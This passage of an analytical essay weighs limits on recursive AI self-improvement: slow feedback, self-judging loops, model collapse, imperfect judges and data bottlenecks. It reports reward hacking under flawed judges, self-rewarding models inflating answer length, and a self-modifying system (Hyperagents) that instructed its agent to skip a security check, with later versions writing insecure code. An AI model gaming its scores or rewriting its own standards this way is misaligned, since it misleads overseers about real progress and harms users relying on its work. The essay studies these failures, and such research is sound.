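Parallel laboratories help much less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. A discovery that needs 20 such experiments in a row, at three months each, takes five years however many laboratories work on it. In principle, a laboratory could prepare for every result in advance. But if each experiment had ten possible results that called for different next steps, preparing for two rounds of results would take 100 branches, and preparing for ten rounds would take 10 billion. A system that was good at predicting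 results could ignore most of these branches, so intelligence can save time here, but only as far as those predictions are accurate.

A learner can also use an early sign of the final outcome instead of waiting for the outcome itself. Like a value estimate in chess, the sign needs evidence that it predicts the outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial counted deaths, patients taking either of two of these drugs had died at more than twice the rate of those taking a placebo. Irregular heartbeats had predicted deaths well until doctors began suppressing them, and discovering this required a trial that waited for the deaths.

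AI research has better early indicators of success than medicine. Developers can often predict a large model's performance by extrapolating from several small ones, each of which may take only hours to train. A full-scale training run still takes weeks or months, and some abilities are hard to predict from small models, so feedback is slower than in a game, though much faster than in a clinical trial.

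Slow feedback is often poor too. Heidelberg University's *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* contrasts games, where rewards are clear, accurate and plentiful, with translation systems that learn from their users. Users sometimes react to a translation but rarely supply a correct one, and their reactions can be ambiguous or misleading. A learner needs more attempts when rewards are noisy, and on a slow task each attempt takes a long time.

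### Self-driving cars

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars to show how slow feedback affects a learning loop otherwise like AlphaZero's. The cars drive, developers use the results to improve the software, and the improved cars drive again. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* summarises their argument that self-driving cars have taken decades, compared with hours for AlphaZero, because safety and practical constraints limit how quickly each version can gain experience.

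Rare events account for some of that time. American drivers have a fatal crash roughly once in 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a self-driving system is no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. At 50,000 miles a year per car, that would take 1,000 cars six years and 10,000 cars about seven months. But regulators and the public are unlikely to accept 10,000 cars until a smaller number have proved safe. A major change to the software may also make some of the earlier miles irrelevant.

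Slow feedback explains only part of the delay in developing self-driving cars. In the 2000s developers also lacked the neural networks that later made cars much better at recognising pedestrians, and driving more test miles wouldn't have produced them. An AI system that invented such methods in a few months could have shortened the delay by years. It would still have needed evidence about rare crashes, and a simulator would have helped with that only as far as it reproduced how real people drive, walk and make mistakes.

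### The steps of AI research

The case for recursive self-improvement depends most on whether AI systems can learn to do research. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagined a company that trains one model to do all the work of a scientist, largely by having people rate its performance on many kinds of task. That year, a machine learning PhD student at Cambridge commented that the chance of this working was about zero.

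The student identified five of ten parts of the research process as especially hard to learn: generating hypotheses, devising experiments, judging which experiments are good, choosing a hypothesis based on the results, and judging the finished paper. In all five, good feedback is hard to give, rewards are sparse, and an attempt can be extremely long. RL with human feedback had so far worked on short tasks with frequent, accurate rewards. Another commenter replied that a similar argument made in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, would have ruled out things that language models could do by 2022.

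The estimate of zero now looks far too confident. Ord cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model succeeded half the time on tasks that took people about an hour and a half, and this task length was doubling every seven months. At that rate, the task length would have reached about 11 hours by December 2026. The 3-SAT algorithm is also hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't learn to generate hypotheses.

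The student's reasons have held up better than the forecast. Labs got these results by training models first on demonstrations and then on tasks that a computer could check, rather than by giving a model one reward at the end of each long research project. Most of these tasks were far shorter than a research project, but the resulting skills carried over to longer work than many people expected. A self-improving loop may therefore not need to learn from year-long attempts in order to carry out year-long projects.

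How far the skills carry over is less certain than the measurements suggest. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa, who works on METR's measurements, points out that labs can turn anything a computer can grade into a training environment, so tests built from such tasks tend to overstate performance on real work. Real research includes choices that are hard to break into short, gradable pieces. A lab choosing which of three research programmes to fund for two years can't learn the result quickly, and it usually never finds out what the other two would have produced.

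## Can an AI tell that it is improving when no checker exists?

A self-improving system proposes many changes to itself and gets better only if it keeps the right ones. When nothing can check those changes, it has to rely on judgement, and the obvious judge is the system itself. This can work for a while because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one.

### Training on the answers it likes best

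Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied a loop that works like this:

1. A model writes many answers to each question.
2. The same model judges each answer.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones it accepted.

Let *J*(*f*) be the average score of model *f*'s answers, and *J*(*f* | *g*) the average score of only those answers that a judge *g* keeps. The generation–verification gap is the difference:

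gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* | *g*) − *J*(*f*)

In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. One round of training raises the average score by at least the gap, minus whatever the retrained model loses by copying the selected answers imperfectly.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly. When it judges its own answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%. The model can still learn a lot from these answers, even though it is a fairly poor judge. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero.

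Song and colleagues measured the gap on two sets of mathematics problems, with 128 answers to each problem. The smallest models had no gap under almost any method of judging, even though they solved some of the problems. Medium and large models had one if they reasoned in writing before scoring an answer. Some medium-sized models gained nothing when they only labeled answers correct or incorrect.

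The researchers also divided the gap by the room left for improvement, which in the example gives 24 out of 60, or 40%. With some methods of judging, this relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute. This is promising for a self-improving loop, since bigger models can gain more from their own judgement. But most models gained nothing on factual recall questions. If a model hasn't learned when a treaty was signed, it has no way to pick the correct date from its guesses.

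### Why the gains stop

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, just as fast in large models as in small ones.

In the 40% example, if the judge's mistakes are random, a second round raises accuracy from 64% to 83% and a third to 93%. If the judge always accepts the same wrong answers, the retrained model writes only answers that the judge accepts, so the second round changes nothing. A model that judges its own work is closer to this second case, because whatever made it write a wrong answer also tends to make it accept that answer. The same weakness affected R-Zero's majority votes, which became less accurate as its problems got harder.

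Song and colleagues also found that the answers became less varied from round to round. Audrey Huang and colleagues call this kind of training "sharpening", because it concentrates a model on answers it already rates highly. Like RL in Yue and colleagues' tests, sharpening makes first attempts more reliable, but the gain comes only once unless the judge improves too.

Adding judges that make different mistakes can help a model keep improving. Song and colleagues found that combining several methods of judging helped, since the methods often disagreed about which answers to accept. Weaver, a system that Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues presented in 2025, combines many weak judges and gives more weight to the ones it estimates to be accurate. With a mid-sized open model writing the answers, it came close to the accuracy of o3-mini, a much stronger reasoner. However, in Song and colleagues' tests,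 the benefit of judging grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the ability of the model being judged, so a fixed judge helps less as the model improves.

Revising an answer without outside feedback runs into the same limit. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) notes that Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own work, levels off after a few rounds, and that models often make their reasoning worse when they try to correct it unaided. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. The revised translations moved towards what the model would have written anyway. A loop that scored only how well the translations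 read would have recorded steady progress and missed the weaker gains in faithfulness.

### Model collapse

Results are worse without any judge. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated this for several generations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

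This is model collapse, and sampling explains much of it. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare subject, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained on that sample won't write about the subject, so neither will later models trained on its output. Each generation loses a few more rare subjects this way.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that nobody has to throw the old data away. Shumailov's team had mostly replaced the data in each round, and when they kept a random tenth of the original text, quality fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser's team kept everything and added each generation's output to the pile. For a simple statistical model they worked out what happens to the error that comes from noise in the data. If each generation's data replaces the last, this error grows in proportion to the number of generations, *n*. If the data accumulates,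 it grows in proportion to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

which never exceeds about 1.65, however many generations follow. Their experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

So collapse is avoidable, and developers do keep their human data. But the reply shows only that a lineage of models can avoid getting much worse. Even when data accumulates, no generation does better than the first. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite a similar result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that even a tiny fraction of model-written data can keep a model from improving as its training set grows. To get better, the loop has to select which outputs to train on. Output that degrades a successor trained on all of it can improve one trained only on the part that a reliable verifier approved.

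### Zenil's argument

The computer scientist Hector Zenil argued in 2026 that self-training cannot improve without bound unless signal keeps coming in from outside. He treats training as a process in which each model learns from a mixture:

α*ₜP*\* + (1 − α*ₜ*)*Pₜ*

Here *P*\* is real data, *Pₜ* is the current model's output, and α*ₜ* is the share of real data in round *t*. He makes three assumptions:

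- Each model learns by matching the distribution of its training data.
- It sees only a finite sample of that data.
- The share of real data shrinks towards zero.

It follows that the models lose variety, as in model collapse, and that their picture of the world drifts at random because nothing pulls it back. Behind this lies a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If *W* is the state of the world, *M* a model and *Y* the model's output, then

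*I*(*W*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model's output can't hold more information about the world than the model does.

AlphaGo Zero is a reason to doubt that the inequality rules out much. The rules of Go fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position, so by the inequality's measure, the self-play that made the program superhuman added nothing to them. That measure includes everything a reasoner with unlimited time could infer, however much computation the inference takes. Much of what people call discovery is working out the consequences of what they already knew.

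The argument therefore doesn't apply to training with a proof checker. The checker changes which outputs the next model learns from, so the model is no longer trained to match its own distribution. The argument doesn't apply to a code executor either, because it returns the actual output of a program where the model had only a guess. If these tools count as outside signal, the third assumption fails instead, but they take little compute and can provide feedback indefinitely.

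Extra computation with no checker is a harder case. A model that votes among its answers, or thinks for an hour before judging them, is also selecting, so Zenil's proof doesn't rule out improvement. But in experiments, Song and colleagues' models stopped improving after a few rounds. Extra computation also can't give a system facts that don't follow from the information it already has, such as how a particular group of patients responded to a drug.

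Zenil recommends combining neural networks with methods that search for explicit programs as a way around the limit. His proof rules out a loop that hardly any lab wants to run. His claim that RL with an imperfect verifier degrades in a similar way is more relevant, and experiments can test it.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove a different limit, that no program can decide in every case whether a change to a system is an improvement. This resembles the theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Programmers can still tell whether most of the programs they write will stop, and a self-improving system would likewise need to judge only enough of its changes correctly.

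### What imperfect judges reward

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a system tries hard to please a flawed judge. They used one large model as a stand-in for what people really want and trained smaller models to imitate its verdicts. Then they selected answers that a small judge liked. The small judge's scores kept rising, while the true score rose for a time and then fell. When they generated *n* answers and kept the judge's favourite, the true gain followed this curve:

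*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

The distance *d* measures how far selection has moved the output from where it started, and α and β are constants that depend on the judge. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β. With better judges, the peak came at a larger *d*. Past the peak, the system is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

The same pressure exists when a model is its own judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a Llama 2 model write answers, grade them out of five and learn to prefer the higher-graded ones. Over three rounds, the share of its answers that a separate judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 10% to 20%, but the answers' average length also rose, from about 1,100 characters to about 2,550. Language models often favour longer answers when judging, so it is hard to say how much of the gain was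 real. A follow-up by Tianhao Wu and colleagues also trained the model's judging, and the model improved further. But as training went on, more and more answers approached the maximum score, which made the scores less useful for selecting the better ones.

Improvement is even harder to judge if the loop can edit its own standards, because a higher score may then reflect a change in the test, as Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. They also describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system that rewrites both an agent and the procedure for improving it. Researchers added tasks that were easier to complete by skipping a security check on websites. The system gave its agent a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds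 on a clean benchmark.

Automatic tests are also imperfect. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and a solution passes if it passes the project's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports METR's finding that maintainers of such projects would reject about half of the passing AI solutions because of poor code quality or broken conventions. Similarly, in METR's *Research Update* (2025), a small study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of tasks, but none of its solutions were ready to merge.

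The finding is easy to overstate, because maintainers also send back many human contributions, usually with comments the author can act on, and the models in both studies are now old. Still, a loop that trains only on whether the tests pass gets no information about what distinguishes the passing patches that maintainers accept from the half they reject. A model trained this way could get much better at SWE-bench while maintainers still rejected half of its passing patches.

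### METR's November 2026 update

METR provides the best recent evidence on how far models' judgement lags behind their performance on checkable work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on both in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

METR defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. The newest models could already do most of them, so the November update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones.

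The length of checkable tasks that AI can finish is growing faster than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The older trend implied a length of only 11 hours.

The "working week" is a rough figure. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in the January set, and most of the human times in the new set are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time is much better established than the horizons. It changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so the "working week" could be anything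 from about two days to more than two weeks.

METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

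The evaluation-design result matters for self-improvement because designing an evaluation means building a judge, which a loop without a checker lacks. If models can't yet design evaluations well enough for METR, people still have to supply the standard that the loop improves against.

Models' designs are improving, though. METR rated those of recent models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Since no design was found to be useful, METR's bar is presumably lower than what its staff would actually adopt. The improvement is still real, and anyone who takes the lack of useful designs as proof of a permanent limit will probably have to revise that view soon.

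Nobody can say how soon, because the judgement tasks are few and their scores don't translate into hours of work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The scores also depend on the people who set the standard. If a model had better taste than METR's staff, it might propose good evaluations that they would wrongly dismiss, and the test would not reveal the mistake. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to rely on much evidence with several plausible interpretations, even with wide access to internal information.

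Other evidence points to the same gap. When METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) later saw a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks with Mythos 5.2, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

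In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate how long a real task can be for models to complete it 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is loose because Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure and the tasks differ from METR's in other ways besides how easily they can be checked. But the adjustment alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

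### Making more work checkable

Rubrics can make some uncheckable work checkable by breaking a vague judgement into many small ones. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for grading answers in 5,000 medical conversations. A criterion might be whether the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. A language model can check that far more reliably than it can rate the whole answer, and developers can use the result as a reward. Similarly, Chen and colleagues report that self-correction still helps somewhat when a model reviews its answer against explicit constraints.

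However, rubrics still depend on people. The doctors were demonstrating how to judge answers rather than how to write them, and a rubric can't reward a good idea that its writers didn't think of. A model could write its own rubrics, but designing a standard of quality is close to the task on which METR's staff found nothing they could use.

Debate is meant to help a judge who knows less than the system. In a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. The judge needn't follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step. In theory, perfect debaters would let a judge settle questions far harder than any it could check alone.

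Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after a debate, compared with 60% without one, and weaker language models reached 76% instead of 48%. But the debaters could read the stories and quote from them. The experiment shows that debate can transfer knowledge that one side already has, but debaters have no such text to quote when nobody knows whether a research idea will work.

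The most impressive result has come from letting the judge think longer. DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, learned to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which a formal checker can't read. DeepSeek trained a judge on proofs that experts had graded, and trained another model to check that the flaws the judge reported were real. As the proof-writer improved and its mistakes became subtler, DeepSeek had the judge analyse each difficult proof many times, then trained it on the combined verdicts. Each round of extra computation reopened the gap between judging and generating that had closed in Song and colleagues' experiments. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest on which the best human score was 90.

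This is a strong argument against the view that self-judgement must stall within a few rounds. It worked on proofs, though, which contain everything a judge needs to check them. If a judge thinks for longer about a plan for a two-year research programme, it may catch bad reasoning and forgotten costs, but the programme's success also depends on experiments that nobody has run.

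## Could a learning method invented in a data centre master work outside it?

An AI system can run experiments on AI inside a data centre, because the code, chips and half-trained models are all there, but it needs results from outside to learn whether a patient recovers or a product sells. The sharpest disagreement of 2026 was over whether a system that had mastered AI research could pick up other work quickly or would need years of practice at it.

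### Reed's argument

Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, makes the case for years of practice in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed expects a system shut up in a data centre to keep raising its test scores without getting much better at anything else. He reasons as follows:

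1. Most skills come only with practice.
2. For most kinds of work, AI companies have no data that would let a model practise.
3. Better sample efficiency, meaning that a learner needs less data or experience to reach a given skill, doesn't help where there is no data at all.
4. Simulation can't fill the gap. Automated researchers couldn't tell whether they had succeeded at a task they don't yet understand, and some of the data comes into existence only when people respond to what a system does.
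5. Systems will therefore learn most work by doing it, out in the economy.

To support the first step, Reed points to the unevenness of models' abilities. Models that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam were far from able to practise law, and kept losing at tic-tac-toe. He takes this as a sign that models get good at whatever they can practise in training, rather than drawing on one general ability that grows with each release.

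The second step rests on the difference between a demonstration and a description. Programmers leave a record of their work as text, but most other people leave advice and commentary about theirs. Reed compares learning from this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He also asks how good coding models would be if the internet had never existed, and guesses that model developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for its absence. Ten billion hours is a year's work for about five million people. He thinks most occupations are now in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

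He probably overstates this for office work. Contracts, court filings and financial reports are themselves the work, and models have been trained on plenty of them. The record usually omits how somebody produced the finished document, and it captures almost nothing of jobs like negotiating a ceasefire.

The part of step 4 about people's responses comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets combine knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no planner could collect. If customers haven't yet decided whether they would pay for a new product, no dataset contains the answer, and a more intelligent simulator can't recover it. Reed compares this to playing the board game Twilight Imperium, where he spends weeks planning a strategy that the other players wreck within minutes.

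Human entrepreneurs don't know what customers will want either, yet some learn it from a handful of launches. Hayek's point implies that an AI system would also have to launch products, but not that it would need more launches than a person. The number it would need depends on its sample efficiency.

### Teaching one skill at a time

The way companies train models today supports Reed's view. He cites the startup Mechanize, which says each of its reinforcement learning (RL) environments takes one engineer a week to build and targets a single failure seen in a leading model. At that rate, fixing 10,000 failures would take 200 engineers about a year.

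Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that the main limit is human expertise. His company trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Designing the training tasks takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and the number available to hire is limited. Recording experts at work is likely to give material too unstructured for current training methods, and a company that rushes will "just produce slop". McIntyre acknowledges that this could change.

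Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a dinner with a biologist who had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel agreed, but argued that laboratories prepare their slides differently and that a working day involves many other small judgements like this, which people learn without anyone building a training pipeline for each. AI labs were also teaching their models to use Excel, which he thought they would have little reason to do if they expected the models to learn on the job soon. He expected the big gains to come from copies of a system learning in many workplaces and pooling what they had learned.

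In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel writes that a person has heard and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

Larger models get more out of each token, but size alone can't close that gap. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 fitted a model's prediction error *L* with the formula

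*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters (weights), *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. Suppose that developers have split their computing power between *N* and *D* in the best way. The *A* term is then 0.28/0.34, or about 82%, of the *B* term. Making the model infinitely large removes the *A* term, so the *B* term can grow by 82% without raising the error, which lets *D* shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. A 50,000-fold gap would still be nearly 6,000-fold. Patel concluded that people must be learning in some different way.

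### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research group Forethought, accepts most of this, but argues in the group's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that companies don't need to teach AI every job with today's methods. He imagines a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms and data alone while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Automated researchers would invent a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does, and companies would then collect that data in a few months.

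Davidson's main argument rests on the distinction between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both games. A physicist would make a poor doctor, though the same brain could have learned medicine. Researchers developed the transformer for language, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. So the uneven abilities Reed describes belong to trained networks, and the algorithm that trains them could still be general.

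People are proof that high sample efficiency is possible. Davidson sees several ways for machines to reach it. Training from scratch could become more efficient, although he admits it is unclear how much it has improved so far. Models could get much better at learning from what is in their context window, probably by storing thoughts in a richer form than words. They could also generate practice material from a small amount of real data. If all of this fell short, automated researchers could search for an entirely new approach.

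To check that a method will work outside the data centre, developers would build it on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones. They might develop it on coding and mathematics, then try it on World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and a government's ageing IT systems, along with a few physical tasks.

### How far do learning algorithms transfer?

Davidson's examples are stronger evidence that a new algorithm would work in other domains than that it would need little data there. Transformers spread from text to images and robots, but they needed enormous collections of images and robot recordings. AlphaZero moved easily between games with exact rules and fast simulators. Self-play worked less well in StarCraft, where it needed human games, and in Diplomacy, where it needed information about human habits. RL rules that a computer discovered on one set of games have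 worked on other tasks, but those tasks were also games. An algorithm chosen for its success on tasks with quick, clean feedback may depend on such feedback.

Davidson points out that evolution shaped the brain for hunting on the savanna, not mathematics, yet the brain learned mathematics anyway. He argues that AI companies should do better because they can test for transfer directly. Reed answers that evolution had a rich supply of real problems to select on, and that without such a supply, researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which of two learning algorithms was better.

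The jump from hunting to string theory is much larger than the one from accounting software to accounting, which favours Davidson. But the brain evolved under conditions that most jobs share and most benchmarks lack: slow results, missing information and other people with plans of their own. An AI company has some exposure to these conditions through its customers, staff and months-long projects, and Reed concedes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding. Davidson also wants some real-world tasks in the test set. Sorting the evidence into "inside" and "outside" the data centre is therefore a little artificial, and the important question is how many slow, messy tasks the test set needs.

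Patel has since moved towards Davidson's side. Earlier in 2026 he had put superintelligence most of a decade away, but AI's success in mathematics persuaded him to change his estimate to 2030, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He thinks AI research suits machines even better than mathematics does, because labs care whether a training recipe works and don't much mind if nobody understands why. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

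Others doubt that machines will invent a fundamentally new way of learning. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large experiments, but not to make later models "dramatically different in nature". *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes exploiting an existing paradigm from creating one. If these doubts are right, Davidson's plan fails early, because it needs a new way of learning and not just faster work on the old one.

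Patel used to agree. In December he found it implausible that a machine without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm behind that ability, which people had failed to find for most of a century. The 3-SAT result weakens that objection, since a model that learned far less efficiently than a child found an algorithm that most experts thought impossible. But the model had an exact problem to solve, and learning like a person isn't defined that precisely.

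Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, tries to supply exact problems that a lab could use as tests. It could measure how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The video game is a good test because it measures learning rather than existing knowledge. The relativity test is stranger because part of the evidence for the theory was an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers reported in 1859, which a model limited to pre-1700 writing would have no way to observe. Silver and Sutton used nearly the same example to argue that a system must act on the world to go beyond Newton's physics.

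Patel also answers the objection that progress depends on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of data collections and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Patel says the better data came mainly from filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without knowing any other field. That is fair for the public pre-training collections in the study, but the study left out the data that companies buy from bankers, lawyers and doctors, which is the kind Reed means.

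### Collecting the data

Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in each job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, the recordings would cover about 300 years of experience per job. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first attempt to learn from the recordings would fail, and that frictions like this would add several years to the process.

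Recording more people doesn't make the recordings longer. Filming a thousand chief executives for four months would capture many decisions, but hardly any of the large ones would play out before the filming stopped. Human executives see only a few such decisions through to the end in a career, so a system with human sample efficiency might also need only a few, but it would still need a source for them.

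The recordings are also demonstrations. They could bring a system up to the level of the people in them, and somewhat beyond it by combining what different people know. To go much further, the system would have to try things nobody in the recordings had tried and see what happened. Under Davidson's plan, AI would therefore move beyond learning from demonstrations in AI research, but would then rely on them to learn everything else.

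A reader commenting on Patel's December essay suggested how that practice could go quickly. A company with tens of thousands of copies at work could collect experience from all of them, find its own weaknesses and build training environments to fix them. Even if it needed 1,000 times as much data as a person, the group might learn a new job sooner than a person would. The reader made an exception for winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

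Firms may also refuse to share their data, since it is often what keeps competitors from copying them. Forethought's paper gives an example of how such refusals could block a deal that would benefit everyone. Three companies that make bread, butter and cheese each earn $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls the remaining ingredient and takes $4, leaving the two sellers with $1 between them, down from $2. So no two companies want to sell first. If all three do sell, at least one gets $3 or less, when it could have earned $4 by holding out.

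Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is, but he expects many firms to accept exclusive deals, in which the AI company trains a model on a firm's data for that firm's use alone. Once one competitor has such a model, the rest will find it hard to go without. This seems likely in software or advertising, but less likely where a few large organisations face little competition, as hospitals often do.

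### The human-quality ceiling and the paradigm tax

Davidson concedes that a shortage of human data would slow the software intelligence explosion itself. His first reason is what he calls the human-quality ceiling, the best training data developers can get from human experts and the things they have built. A good undergraduate's worked solution is below that ceiling, and companies have been getting closer to it by hiring better demonstrators. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training.

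Once a system surpasses the best human experts, developers can't hire anyone to give it better demonstrations. It would have to produce better examples than any it had seen, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time and then training its successor to do as well with less thinking. AlphaGo Zero did this by training its network to predict the moves its search chose. The system could also set itself problems harder than any people have solved, because posing a hard problem and checking the answer is usually easier than solving it. Davidson expects this to work but to require more resources than copying experts.

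He adds that data is already close to the ceiling in many areas, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect must be small. Mathematics supports his argument, since models are now solving problems that had defeated the best mathematicians, and the pace has increased. But mathematics has proof checkers, and in work where models can't reliably recognise a better answer, they can't tell which of the examples they produced after long reasoning are above the ceiling.

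His second concession is the "paradigm tax". Davidson expects AI to match human researchers while it is still a slow learner, because its speed, numbers and enormous amount of reading will compensate. Today's models know the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs. If a system invents a replacement, no such material will exist. The system can write a paper and add it to the next model's training data, but a slow learner needs far more than one paper. It would have to generate a great many worked examples, or pass over promising techniques because it couldn't use them well. Either would slow it down, and it might fall below human researchers on techniques it had invented.

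The tax disappears once machines learn as efficiently as people. One commenter doubts that a self-improvement loop could accelerate before then, because a slow learner's research taste, its sense of which experiments are worth running, would go out of date as the field moved. Davidson's plan would then be circular, since it would need efficient learners to invent efficient learning. Davidson expects human researchers to keep doing the parts of the work with little data in the early stages, which would avoid the problem for as long as the researchers can follow what the machines are doing.

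### Does the handicap stay the same size?

Davidson claims that the ceiling and the tax slow every step of the loop by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. In his example, a bottleneck stretches one step from four months to six and the next from one month to 1.5. He would be surprised if the bottlenecks more than doubled the total time.

Suppose each improvement takes two-thirds as long as the one before. The table shows how many months the first four would take under various handicaps.

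| Step | No handicap | Constant 1.5-fold handicap | 1.5-fold handicap from step 2 on | Handicap grows 1.5-fold per step | Fixed three-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 12 | 6.6 |

Davidson is right that a constant handicap still leaves each step shorter than the last. But if the handicap grows by a factor *g* per step, and each step would otherwise take a fraction ρ of the time of the one before, progress accelerates only while ρ*g* is less than 1. If ρ is two-thirds and the handicap grows 1.5-fold per step, every step takes 12 months. If the handicap grows faster than that, each step takes longer than the last.

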